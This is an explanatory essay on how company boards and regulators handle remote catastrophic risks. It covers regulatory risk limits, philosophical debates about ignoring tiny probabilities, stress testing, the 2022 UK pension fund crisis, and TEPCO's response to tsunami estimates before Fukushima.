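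Compulsory insurance is better in theory. An insurer that covered the full $200 billion would have to charge at least $20 million a year, or $10 million with the safeguard in place, so the company would save $10 million in premiums by spending $5 million on the safeguard. But this works only if the insurer can check the safeguard. Shavell points out that insurers may be unable to tell how well a utility trains its nuclear operators, and a fully insured utility has no financial reason to pay for training that does not lower its premium.

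The insurer must also be able to pay. Solvency II requires insurers to hold capital against a 1-in-200-year loss, but an insurer can meet that requirement with almost no extra capital for a single 1-in-10,000-year loss. If that loss exceeds the insurer's assets, the insurer's shareholders have the same reason to neglect it as the plant's shareholders do.

A safety regulator can avoid these difficulties by ordering the company to install the safeguard. But Shavell argues that the regulator has to know which safeguards to require, and that a company that complies still does not pay for the risk that remains. Even with the safeguard, the plant causes $10 million of expected harm a year. If the plant is worth $8 million a year to its owners and nothing extra to anyone else, they will keep it open even though society would be better off if it closed. Shavell also considers criminal penalties,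 since a director can fear prison even when the company has nothing more to lose.

### Limits that regulators have set

Regulators in several industries have published numerical limits, and some proposals for limiting the risk from AI borrow from them. Each limit covers a different kind of harm:

| Where | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK workplaces | Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
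| UK workplaces | Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK major industrial sites | An accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US reactors | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US reactors | A large, early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Large airliners | Each type of failure that could destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
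| Large airliners | Each type of failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people on board | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |

HSE set the British limits after an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked it to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. It treats any risk above the limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. It chose 1 in 1,000 as the most that any large group of workers should have to tolerate for much of their working lives, and set the limit for the public ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them. HSE admits that these limits rarely matter in practice. For example, construction workers in Britain had about a 1-in-21,000 chance of dying at work in 1999–2000.

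HSE also has a lower boundary of one in a million a year, below which it calls a risk "broadly acceptable". Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, so a risk of one in a million adds a ten-thousandth to it. People accept similar risks from using electricity.

The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people has a more political origin. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials studied the danger that oil and chemical installations posed to residents of Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed their reports, and after the companies made improvements, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that judgement, and warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam.

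American reactor limits start from the risks that people already face. In 1986 the NRC decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Americans then had about a 1-in-2,000 annual chance of dying in an accident, so a plant could add about 1 in 2 million a year. Because deaths are difficult to calculate, the NRC uses core damage and large releases as substitutes. Worldwide, there has been roughly one core-melt accident per 6,700 reactor-years, which is more frequent than the NRC's core-damage goal allows.

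Aviation officials set a limit for each type of failure by dividing up a limit for all of them. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of those accidents. The officials therefore allowed all system failures together a rate of one per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could destroy it, so they limited each type to one per billion flight hours. They also require manufacturers to ensure that no single failure can destroy an aircraft, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

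### Meeting a limit is not always enough

A company in Britain must stay below the upper limits and also reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Suppose the $200 billion disaster would kill at least 50 people. At 1 in 10,000 a year, it is within HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, but the company would still have to buy the safeguard because it prevents twice as much harm as it costs. Analysts often assume that the limit falls in proportion to the death toll. If so, the limit for a disaster that would kill at least 500 people is 1 in 50,000, and the plant would exceed it even with the safeguard.

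British regulators have also favoured safety in this comparison by allowing a company to refuse a measure only if its cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If that means ten times the benefit, the break-even probability for the safeguard falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* notes that a court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law, which requires employers only to do what is reasonably practicable.

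The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* agrees that the test should change, and gives an example of a limit becoming too strict. Nuclear regulators combined HSE's one-in-a-million boundary with the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation raises the risk of a fatal cancer by 5%. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, the level at which inspectors normally stop pressing a plant to reduce the public's exposure. A flight across the Atlantic gives a passenger about four times that dose, and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year. The review found that companies and regulators treat the level as a target, although its defenders say it only tells inspectors when to stop. The regulators had also lowered their dose targets in 2006 because plants were getting cleaner, not because anyone had found radiation to be more dangerous.

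The review recommends that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should count as ALARP unless there are strong reasons to the contrary. At present, HSE seldom presses for further safety measures below that level, but a company must still take any that are reasonably practicable. The recommendation would bring the boundary much closer to a true cut-off, below which a company could normally stop adding safety measures. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would examine how the nuclear industry interprets these levels. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government asked the panel to report by June 2026 and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

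Companies can misuse the existing limits too. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that industry often misunderstands HSE's figures, which HSE describes as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would go further than regulators and treat a small enough probability as zero. The idea began with a puzzle called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should ignore outcomes with a very small probability, according to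 Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*.

In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed that anyone could treat a probability of about 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He calculated that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day, and men of that age do not worry about dying before tomorrow.

The modern version concerns expected utility, which replaces money with a measure of how much each outcome matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls maximising expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally, but lists unlimited value as one of the main challenges to it. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest gives handing over the wallet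 the higher expected utility. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, objects that people who reason this way will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He would set very small probabilities to zero before calculating expected utility, whatever is at stake.

Monton thinks the right cut-off varies from person to person, and puts his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, so his view gives no support to a director who dismisses a 1-in-a-million disaster. Buffon's cut-off is high enough to matter to a board, but he applied it to a single day. Whether the disaster in the worked example falls below it depends on the period the board chooses, because the probability is 1 in 10,000 over a year, but about 1 in 3.65 million over a day and 1 in 250 over 40 years.

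### Objections to cut-offs

The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that a cut-off leads people to make choices they can foresee regretting. Suppose a company ignores any probability below one in a million. One of its plants has a 1% chance of overheating next year. If that happens and the company has no spare valve, the plant has a 1-in-50,000 chance of exploding. Without the valve, the overall chance of an explosion is 1 in 5 million, so the company sells its spare for scrap. If the plant then overheats, the chance rises to 1 in 50,000, and the company will pay far more than the scrap price to get the valve back, as it could have predicted when it made the sale. Kosonen shows that someone could exploit such reversals with a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but leave whoever accepts them certain to be worse off.

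Another objection is that setting a probability to zero affects every choice the event is relevant to. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who does this will refuse any bet on the event. The company above would not pay a dollar for a policy that paid $1 billion after an explosion, although the policy would be worth about $200.

A cut-off also needs a rule for deciding what counts as one possibility. In a raffle with 10 million tickets, each ticket has a 1-in-10-million chance of winning, so a cut-off of one in a million applied to each result separately would ignore every possible result. Supporters can avoid this by ignoring only the best and worst outcomes, up to a combined probability equal to the cut-off. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this sort either lets tiny probabilities dictate choices after all or produces circular preferences,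 such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has some trouble of this kind. They call a theory "timid" if it sometimes gives up any improvement in the outcome, however large, to avoid a slight loss of probability. A board with a cut-off of one in a million is timid about bad outcomes, because it would rather face a 0.99-in-a-million chance of destroying a city than a 1.01-in-a-million chance of losing a warehouse. They call a theory "reckless" if it gives up something certain and very good for a minuscule chance of something vastly better. A reckless board would accept certain ruin to avoid a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a sufficiently terrible disaster. A theory can avoid being either timid or reckless only by accepting circular preferences or something like them.

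### Why some philosophers accept recklessness

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a vast benefit can outweigh a certain good. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, defend it. One argument for it, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls the continuum argument, proceeds in small steps. Saving a million people with a probability of 99.9% seems better than saving a thousand for certain. Saving a billion with a probability of 99.8% seems better still. If it is always worth giving up a thousandth of the probability for a benefit a thousand times larger, then after about 14,000 steps the probability is below one in a million and the gamble is still better than saving a thousand people for certain. Anyone who rejects that result has to say which step was a mistake, which is difficult because each step looks reasonable.

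The argument needs benefits that can grow without limit. A company's decisions seldom involve such benefits, and the ordinary calculation already prevents a board from spending much on remote risks. If the disaster had a probability of one in a million, halving that probability would be worth $100,000 a year to society. At one in a billion, it would be worth $100. A cut-off would change the decision only by making the board refuse precautions that cost less than these small amounts, which is hard to justify. The calculation would lead to extravagant spending only if someone estimated the possible harm at many thousands of times $200 billion, and the board could then question that estimate as well as the probability.

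### Splitting one risk and adding up a thousand

Cut-offs have a more practical weakness, which is that a manager could get a risk dismissed by dividing it into enough separate causes. Suppose the $200 billion disaster has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the engineers divide it into 20 equally likely causes, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. A board that applies a cut-off of one in a million to each cause will dismiss all 20, even though together they account for an expected loss of $2 million a year. If the engineers had listed only five causes, each would have had a probability of 1 in 500,000 and the board would have examined them all.

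Dividing an expected loss among its causes does not reduce it. Each of the 20 causes contributes $100,000 a year, so the total is $2 million a year however the engineers group them. A safeguard that cost $0.5 million a year and halved the total would be worth twice its price, even though every cause it addressed was below the cut-off.

HSE has had to guard against splitting in its own rules. For accidents with many deaths, it assesses all the chemical units that a company controls on one site as a single activity. It also assesses the risk to a hypothetical worker who stays in the job for a fixed period. Otherwise, an employer with a job that carries a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of death could replace the worker every three months. Each of the four workers would face a risk of only 1 in 4,000, but the expected number of deaths would be the same.

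A similar problem appears when there are many companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of causing a $200 billion disaster, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 1% a year, or 39% over 50 years. If every board ignored annual risks below 1 in 50,000, none would act, and the public should expect about one such disaster a century. The combined expected loss is $2 billion a year, or $2 million per company, so society would gain if a company could halve its risk for less than $1 million a year. A board that calculated its own expected loss would reach the right answer without knowing how many other companies there were.

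Companies still need a way to decide what to study first, because nobody can analyse 10,000 hazards in detail. A screening level can work if the company applies it to the total risk over a stated period, keeps a tally of the risks it has set aside and still takes cheap precautions. Aviation officials did something like this when they divided the risk allowed for a whole aircraft among its possible failures. A company should also be slow to believe that a risk is below one in a million, since the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the result.

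### When the worst cases dominate

The worked example assumes only one size of disaster, but a real plant could cause larger and rarer ones. The table gives the public's expected annual loss if there are three possible sizes, under different assumptions about how quickly probability falls as size increases. In every column, the $200 billion disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Size of disaster | Each size 100 times rarer than the last | Each size 10 times rarer | Each size 5 times rarer |
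|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $2 trillion | $2 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| $20 trillion | $0.2 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Total | $22.2 million | $60 million | $140 million |

If the probability falls quickly with size, the board can ignore the larger disasters without changing its answer. If it falls slowly, those disasters account for most of the expected loss, even though the largest has a probability of only 1 in 250,000 a year. If each size is ten times rarer than the last, a fourth disaster of $200 trillion would add another $20 million, and each further row would raise the total again.

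In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change presents this problem in an extreme form. Scientists have little evidence of how a much hotter world would behave. A modeller estimating the spread of a bell curve from a few observations should forecast with a fatter-tailed curve, the Student t, to allow for error in the estimate. Weitzman also assumed that people suffer more from each further cut in what they can consume. Under one common formula, if losing 90% of consumption lowers welfare by nine units, losing 99% lowers it by 99 and losing 99.9% lowers it by 999. If each step is only ten times less likely than the one before, each adds about the same amount to the expected loss, which therefore has no limit.

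Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Read literally, it would justify giving up almost everything today to reduce the danger, which he didn't recommend. He accepted that analysts have to put some limit on how bad the worst case can be, but argued that their answer then depends heavily on the limit they choose, and that they have little evidence for choosing it.

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the loss of welfare must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should spend without limit to prevent even a tiny chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid, and no society does that. In his own model, extreme assumptions produced a catastrophe only when he combined a very sensitive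 climate, damage that rises steeply with temperature and governments that fail to respond.

The objection about unlimited losses is persuasive, because nothing a company does can cost the public an infinite amount. Nordhaus's point about governments is less useful to a plant's directors, because governments can change their policies as the climate warms over decades, but an explosion leaves no time to change course. Weitzman's worry still applies to the table, even though every figure in it is finite. A modeller who stopped at losses of $200 billion would report an expected loss of $20 million a year, and one who continued to $20 trillion might report $140 million. Directors should therefore ask what the largest loss in the calculation is and why the modeller stopped there.

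## Testing the decision with scenarios that carry no probability

Some critics of risk models would leave the probability out of the board paper altogether. They want directors to ask what an extreme event would do to the company instead of how likely it is. The hurricane insurer's board would set aside its 1-in-200 figure and find out how big a storm would have to be to ruin the company.

### Why some critics would drop the probability

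Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader, and his co-authors Daniel Goldstein and Mark Spitznagel argued in a 2009 *Harvard Business Review* article that managers cannot predict extreme events and should not try. They want managers to estimate the impact of such an event and plan for the consequences, according to *The Six Mistakes Executives Make in Risk Management*, the NC State ERM Initiative's summary of the article. They also recommend low debt and some spare capacity, even if these look inefficient.

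Taleb set out the statistical case in *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his 2011 testimony to the US Congress. He calculated the kurtosis of decades of daily price changes for 43 share indices, currencies, bonds and commodities. Kurtosis measures fat tails by adding up the fourth powers of the price changes. A single day accounted for 94% of the total in 46 years of silver prices, and for 79% in 56 years of the S&P 500. If price changes followed a normal curve, the largest of 10,000 daily changes would account for about 0.6%. A statistician whose records lacked that one day of silver prices would get a very different idea of how dangerous silver is.

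He also thinks an unreliable number does harm even when people know it is unreliable. He cites an experiment in which German judges rolled dice before sentencing and gave 50% longer sentences when the dice showed a high number.

Taleb would rather change how much a company can lose than estimate the probability of the loss. An insurer can cap its losses by limiting how much cover it sells on one coast. He notes that capping each policy is not enough, because many capped claims can add up to a loss that is effectively unlimited.

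The economist John Kay makes a different argument, that most extreme results come from events that modellers left out of their models. Kay (2015) gives the example of the Swiss franc, which Switzerland pegged to the euro from 2011 until January 2015. Some banks estimated their risk from the franc's past daily movements, and a few even used data from the years of the peg. When the peg ended, Goldman Sachs described the franc's move as more than 20 standard deviations. It was foreseeable that the peg might end, but not when.

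In another column, Kay says that if a coin lands heads ten times in a row, a biased coin or a cheat is a more likely explanation than luck. Ord and colleagues made a similar argument about reports that claim tiny probabilities. Kay adds that insurers fail because of asbestos claims, court judgments or fraud, none of which appears in the models behind the 0.5% standard.

Kay's examples show that models leave out important dangers, but a list of scenarios can leave out asbestos just as easily. He accepts that nobody can attach a probability to an event nobody has imagined, and nobody can write a scenario for it either. Scenarios should work better for dangers like the end of the Swiss peg, which people can describe even though there are no past cases to count.

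### A storm that the insurer survives on paper

In a stress scenario, a company describes a severe event and works out its effects without giving it a probability. Suppose the hurricane insurer has £100 million of capital. For each storm, it pays the first £40 million of claims, its reinsurers pay the next £140 million, and it pays anything above that. The directors choose a scenario in which a storm causes £180 million of claims.

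The insurer's own loss is £40 million, which leaves it with £60 million of capital. The directors then ask when the payments will be made. Homeowners want their £180 million within three months, but the reinsurers take six months to pay. The insurer can raise only £150 million by selling all its bonds, so it is £30 million short even though it is solvent. A bank credit line, or a clause that makes the reinsurers pay sooner, would solve the problem. The directors found this shortfall without knowing how often such storms occur.

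They should also try other sizes of storm. If the claims are £240 million, a third more than in the original scenario, the insurer loses £100 million, two and a half times as much. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Schmieder, Kinda, Taleb and colleagues, 2012) warns that a stress test can mislead when the model or its inputs are wrong, and proposes a further test to detect losses that accelerate as the shock grows. Anyone who tested only the £180 million storm would miss the point at which the insurer's reinsurance runs out.

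### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test starts from the failure of the company and works back to the events that could cause it. The directors first have to say what failure means. A company usually fails before its capital reaches zero, so suppose that the regulator would stop this insurer from selling new policies if its capital fell to £40 million. The point of failure is then a loss of £60 million. The directors and their staff look for ways to lose that much:

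| Path to a £60 million loss | Early sign | Action to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| One storm with £200 million of claims | Coastal policies grow faster than the reinsurance | Buy more reinsurance, or limit coastal policies |
| Two storms in a year, with £40 million and £20 million of claims | The first storm of the year costs more than £20 million | Buy cover for a second storm |
| A storm with £120 million of claims, and the failure of a reinsurer that provides a quarter of the cover | The reinsurer pays late, or a rating agency downgrades it | Spread the cover among more reinsurers |
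| A court rules that old policies cover floods, which adds £60 million of claims | Homeowners sue other insurers over similar wording | Rewrite the policies |

The two-storm path might surprise the directors, because neither storm is large and the reinsurers would pay nothing for either. The fourth path could happen without a storm this year.

The exercise also helps the directors vote on selling more hurricane cover. If the plan adds 50% more policies on the same coast, every storm there will cause 50% more in claims. A storm that would cause £133 million of claims today would then cause £200 million and ruin the company. Unless the directors buy more reinsurance, the plan would therefore expose the company to ruin from a storm one-third smaller than it would take today.

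Early signs can be hard to find. Taleb says large crises have no predecessors, whereas Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in her speech *This time is different?* (2026) that they do not arrive without warning. They are talking about different kinds of warning. Her examples are signs of growing weakness, such as rising debt and falling caution, which a company can measure even when it does not know what will set off the crisis. Most of the signs in the table are of this kind. Wharton Executive Education's *Nano Tools for Leaders* (2018) says that managers preoccupied with immediate problems tend to ignore small signs of disaster, which is a reason to write the signs down beforehand and name someone to watch them.

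The board also has to decide who may stop operations. A sales manager who earns commission should not decide whether to keep selling coastal policies after an expensive storm. The board could authorise the chief risk officer to stop sales as soon as one storm costs £20 million, without asking the chief executive, and require a board vote to restart them. O'Reilly's *What Does a Risk Manager Do?* points out that people get little time to think in a crisis and that their instincts are often wrong. However, stopping sales does not affect policies the insurer has already sold, so the directors would need to arrange cover for a second storm before the season starts.

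### How regulators use scenarios

Central banks run the best-known stress tests. In 2025 the Bank of England tested Britain's seven largest banks against a deep recession in which house prices fell 28%, unemployment reached 8.5% and the Bank's interest rate rose to 8%. It concluded that all seven could keep lending. The Prudential Regulation Authority scheduled a live exercise for general insurers in May 2026. It planned to reveal a series of disasters over about three weeks, with insurers responding as events unfolded. This is close to the practical dry run that the chairman of Hiscox asked for in 2015.

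Regulators use reverse stress tests too. British banks and insurers have had to test their business plans to the point of failure since 2010. For 2026, the European Central Bank asked 110 banks to start from a fall of at least three percentage points in their main capital ratio and to describe geopolitical events that could cause it.

Britain's corporate governance code applies a similar idea to listed companies in every industry. Since 2014 it has called for boards to state whether they expect the company to keep operating and paying its debts over a period they choose. Under official guidance, directors should consider "severe but plausible" scenarios, but they also choose the scenarios and can easily pick ones that the company survives. They have less room to do this in a reverse stress test, because it starts from the company's failure. In 2023 the government drafted a rule that would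 have required the largest companies to carry out such a test, but withdrew it before it took effect.

### The pension funds that passed a one-point test

In 2022 a crisis in British pension funds showed how a stress test can go wrong. Many employers' pension schemes have promised to pay fixed pensions decades from now. When long-term interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to meet those promises. Schemes guard against this by holding gilts, British government bonds that rise in price when rates fall. In liability-driven investment (LDI), schemes put money into funds that borrowed to buy more gilts, and kept the rest in assets such as shares. Cunliffe (2022), a letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, put the total in LDI strategies at over £1 trillion.

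Suppose a liability-driven investment (LDI) fund holds £100 of gilts, bought with £25 from pension schemes and £75 of borrowed money. If the gilts make a single payment in 20 years, a rise of one percentage point in their yield cuts their price by about 18%, which leaves £7 of the schemes' £25. A rise of 1.6 points cuts the price by about 27%, and the fund then owes £2 more than it owns. This fund's gilts were initially worth four times its own money. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Markets* (2022), Baroness Bowles said that four times was common and that some funds had reached seven. At seven times, a one-point rise would wipe out all of the fund's own money.

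In 2018 the Bank had checked whether the pension schemes that used the most derivatives could find enough cash if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point. According to Cunliffe, other tests also assumed a rise of one point at most. That seemed severe, because the largest one-day rise in long-term gilt yields since 2000 was 0.29 points. In September 2022 the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points in a few days. (Breeden's *Risks from leverage* (2022) gives 1.3 points.)

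The rise accelerated on Friday 23 September, when the government announced its growth plan, with large tax cuts. That day, LDI managers first told the Bank they were concerned. By Monday night they were warning that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of gilts in a short time, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. On Tuesday the 30-year yield rose another 0.67 percentage points between morning and evening, and several managers said their funds were likely to owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next day. The Bank began buying gilts on Wednesday, and the yield fell by more than a full percentage point that day. It bought £19.3 billion over the 13 days of the operation.

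Bowles complained that the one-point test relied too much on history and did not "think widely enough". Cunliffe replied to similar criticism that the move far exceeded anything on record. Both are right about the size, but the test also missed two problems that testing a larger rise in yields would not have fixed. Breeden explains that the smaller schemes in shared funds usually had a week, and sometimes two, to provide more money, but yields moved faster than that. Many of these schemes were better off overall because higher rates had cut the cost of their pension promises, yet they could not get cash to the fund in time. The hurricane insurer had the same trouble getting cash from its reinsurers.

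The funds were also all selling the same bonds. If one fund sells £1 billion of gilts to raise cash, the price hardly changes, but when they all sell, the price falls, their cushions shrink and they have to sell more. A fund that tested itself in isolation would have missed this. In a speech, Hall (2023), a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, observes that a scheme that does not meet a call for cash turns out to have held a temporary bet with borrowed money rather than a permanent hedge.

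A trustee who had started by assuming the fund had failed could have asked how far yields would have to rise to use up the cushion, how many days the scheme would need to find cash, and who else would be selling. None of these questions requires a probability. They are easier to think of now than they were in 2018, though the Bank did warn about LDI borrowing that year.

### The standard set afterwards

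In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Such a rise would cut the price of the 20-year gilt by about 39%, so a fund with no other assets could hold gilts worth at most about two and a half times its own money. The committee also expected schemes to be able to deliver cash within five days, and wanted funds that would have to wait longer for cash to withstand a larger rise. The Pensions Regulator (2024) says it issued guidance within a month.

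The Bank of England's *LDI minimum resilience* (2023) explains how staff arrived at the figure of 2.5 points. They based 0.8 points on the worst five-day moves of the previous ten years and added 1.7 points for a shock they describe as a 1-in-100-year event. That shock is about as large as the move of September 2022. If staff had used the same method a month before the crisis, they would almost certainly have chosen a much smaller shock, because the largest earlier move was less than half as large.

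Between late March and late May 2023, yields on 30-year inflation-linked gilts rose by 0.82 percentage points, and the funds raised new money without a crisis. In *The building blocks of resilience*, Breeden (2023) took this as a sign that the framework was working broadly as intended. But the largest five-day rise was only 0.27 percentage points, so although the episode tested whether funds would ask for cash early, it hardly tested whether they could survive a shock like that of September 2022.

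The Bank also tried to test the whole market at once. In an exercise completed in 2024, it gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same sudden shock, collected their planned responses, and then asked them to respond again to the combined effect of those responses. In December 2025 it began a similar exercise on private equity and private lending. Borrowing in the gilt market has also shifted towards other investors. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reports that hedge funds had borrowed about £100 billion against gilts, so a regulator who prepared only for another pension fund crisis would overlook them.

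### "Plausible" as an unstated probability

A director who rejects a scenario as implausible has judged its probability without giving a number. Regulators also judge probability when they choose scenarios. The "severe but plausible" shock for LDI funds is a 1-in-100-year event, and the Bank uses 1-in-100 outcomes to guide parts of its bank stress test, such as the paths for unemployment and house prices. British rules on reverse stress tests require firms to assess how likely the ruinous events are. Breeden says that nobody expects LDI funds to insure themselves against every possible shock. Someone therefore has to decide which shocks they should insure against, and likelihood is bound to affect that decision.

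Removing the probability from a scenario doesn't solve Taleb's problem with unreliable numbers either. The one-point rise was meant as a test, but people throughout the industry seem to have treated it as the largest move they needed to prepare for.

A board with 50 scenarios cannot prepare fully for all of them, and ranking them one by one would achieve little because, as Kay himself writes, there is "almost zero probability" that any particular imagined scenario will happen. As with the disaster that engineers split into 20 causes, the board needs to know the combined chance, in this case the chance that some mixture of storms and unpaid claims will cost the insurer £60 million.

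Directors can make the list manageable by grouping scenarios according to what the company would run out of. If 30 of the 50 end with the insurer short of cash, one credit line may deal with most of them. The board then has to compare a few remedies, and for that it can use rough bands of probability. Suppose failure would cost the insurer's owners £100 million, and each remedy would close its path completely. The break-even probability is then the remedy's annual cost divided by £100 million:

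| Path to failure | Directors' estimate of the annual probability | Annual cost of the remedy | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moderate storms | 1 in 20 to 1 in 80 | £1 million | 1 in 100 |
| A storm and a failed reinsurer | 1 in 200 to 1 in 3,000 | £20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One very large storm | 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 | £500,000 | 1 in 200 |
| A court ruling on floods | Nobody can say | £50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

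The directors should buy cover for a second storm and spread their reinsurance more widely, because even their lowest estimates are above the break-even probabilities. Better estimates would not change either decision. For the very large storm, the estimates range from below 1 in 200 to above it, so it is worth paying the actuaries to improve their hurricane model.

The directors can decide what to do about the court ruling without estimating its probability closely. They need only decide whether they are confident that the chance is below 1 in 2,000 a year. If they are not, they should pay the lawyers £50,000 to review the policies. A board that sorted its list by probability might instead put the ruling at the bottom because it has no number.

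## Fukushima and the liability of directors warned of a remote disaster

Directors who do not act on a remote danger may later have to defend that decision in court. The largest case of this kind concerns Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. Nearly three years before the meltdowns there in March 2011, the company's engineers learned that a tsunami could flood the site. Judges in Tokyo have since disagreed about what the directors should have done in response.

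### The estimates that TEPCO had

TEPCO designed the first reactor in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest measured nearby. The buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the port's reference level. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants, and TEPCO used it to raise its design tsunami height to 5.7 metres. According to the Science Council of Japan's *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), the society's reference material mapped no earthquake sources along the ocean trench off Fukushima.

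In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a type that causes unusually large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along the trench. According to court papers published by Japan's science ministry (MEXT, 2026), seismologists had counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, and they treated the trench as one zone because its structure was similar from north to south. That rate implies about a 20% chance of another within 30 years. For any one stretch of the trench, the headquarters put the 30-year chance at about 6%, or roughly 1 in 500 a year.

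None of the three earthquakes had occurred off Fukushima, and some scientists thought the evidence was weak. Within days, a critic wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee that the assessment was far more uncertain than earlier ones for other regions and that the committee should say so. According to MEXT, the chairman replied that the committee recognised the problem. In 2003 the headquarters gave its own estimates of location and frequency a C for reliability, on a scale from A to D.

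TEPCO's engineers presented a trial calculation of tsunami probabilities at a conference in Miami in July 2006. In *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006), they used a "logic tree" to set out competing assumptions and plotted how often a tsunami would exceed each height, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The probabilities people quote from this work are doubtful. Hot Air's *Japanese company knew tsunami could wreck nuke plant* (2011), which repeats a Reuters report, gives a chance of roughly 10% in 50 years that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences, on the most conservative assumptions. That is about 1 in 475 a year. A speaker using the name Woody had shown nuclear engineers a similar figure, 1 in 400, but withdrew it when he learned it was for Yamada, a town on a much more exposed coast. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident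 Analysis Report* describes the work as an experiment to test the method and gives no probabilities.

In another exercise in 2006, regulators and power companies considered a stress scenario in which water rose one metre above the ground at several plants. For Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi, which stands on higher ground than Units 1 to 4, that meant a 14-metre tsunami. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) reports that the group recognised that seawater could flow into the turbine building and disable the power equipment. The summary of the exercise, which TEPCO (2012) later released, calls the water level purely hypothetical. The regulator never checked whether the companies passed the finding on to their managers.

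In 2007 the regulator's technical agency studied how a flood like one that swamped the basements of a French plant in 1999 would affect Japanese reactors. It estimated that such a flood would have a 3.5% chance of causing core damage in reactors of the same type as Fukushima's Units 2 to 5. For each of the 15 other incidents it had studied in the same way, the chance was below 1 in 100 million. The Science Council says the agency recommended watertight doors.

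### From 15.7 metres to more study

TEPCO also had to review its plants under new seismic guidelines, and by December 2007 its civil engineers had decided to adopt the government's assessment. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated what would happen if the source of a great 1896 tsunami were moved to the sea off Fukushima. In the calculation, the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and stood 2.6 metres deep around the Unit 4 reactor building. It reached 9.3 metres near Unit 2 and 10.2 metres near Unit 5.

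The journalist Okuyama, in *TEPCO and its governance*, reconstructs what followed from trial records. The civil engineers began planning a breakwater and a seawall. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a manager above them, later told prosecutors that he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought it unrealistic to build for it. He also admitted there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the government's assessment and to keep the old design height in the meantime. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His group manager saw the decision as "buying time".

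By TEPCO's account, the company waited almost a year, until June 2009, to ask the society to work out a suitable earthquake model. That summer the engineers proposed a joint team to plan countermeasures. A manager from another group questioned whether they could take the problem to the manufacturers, who were very busy, before the water level was settled. The engineers had to agree, because Muto had left the water level to the society.

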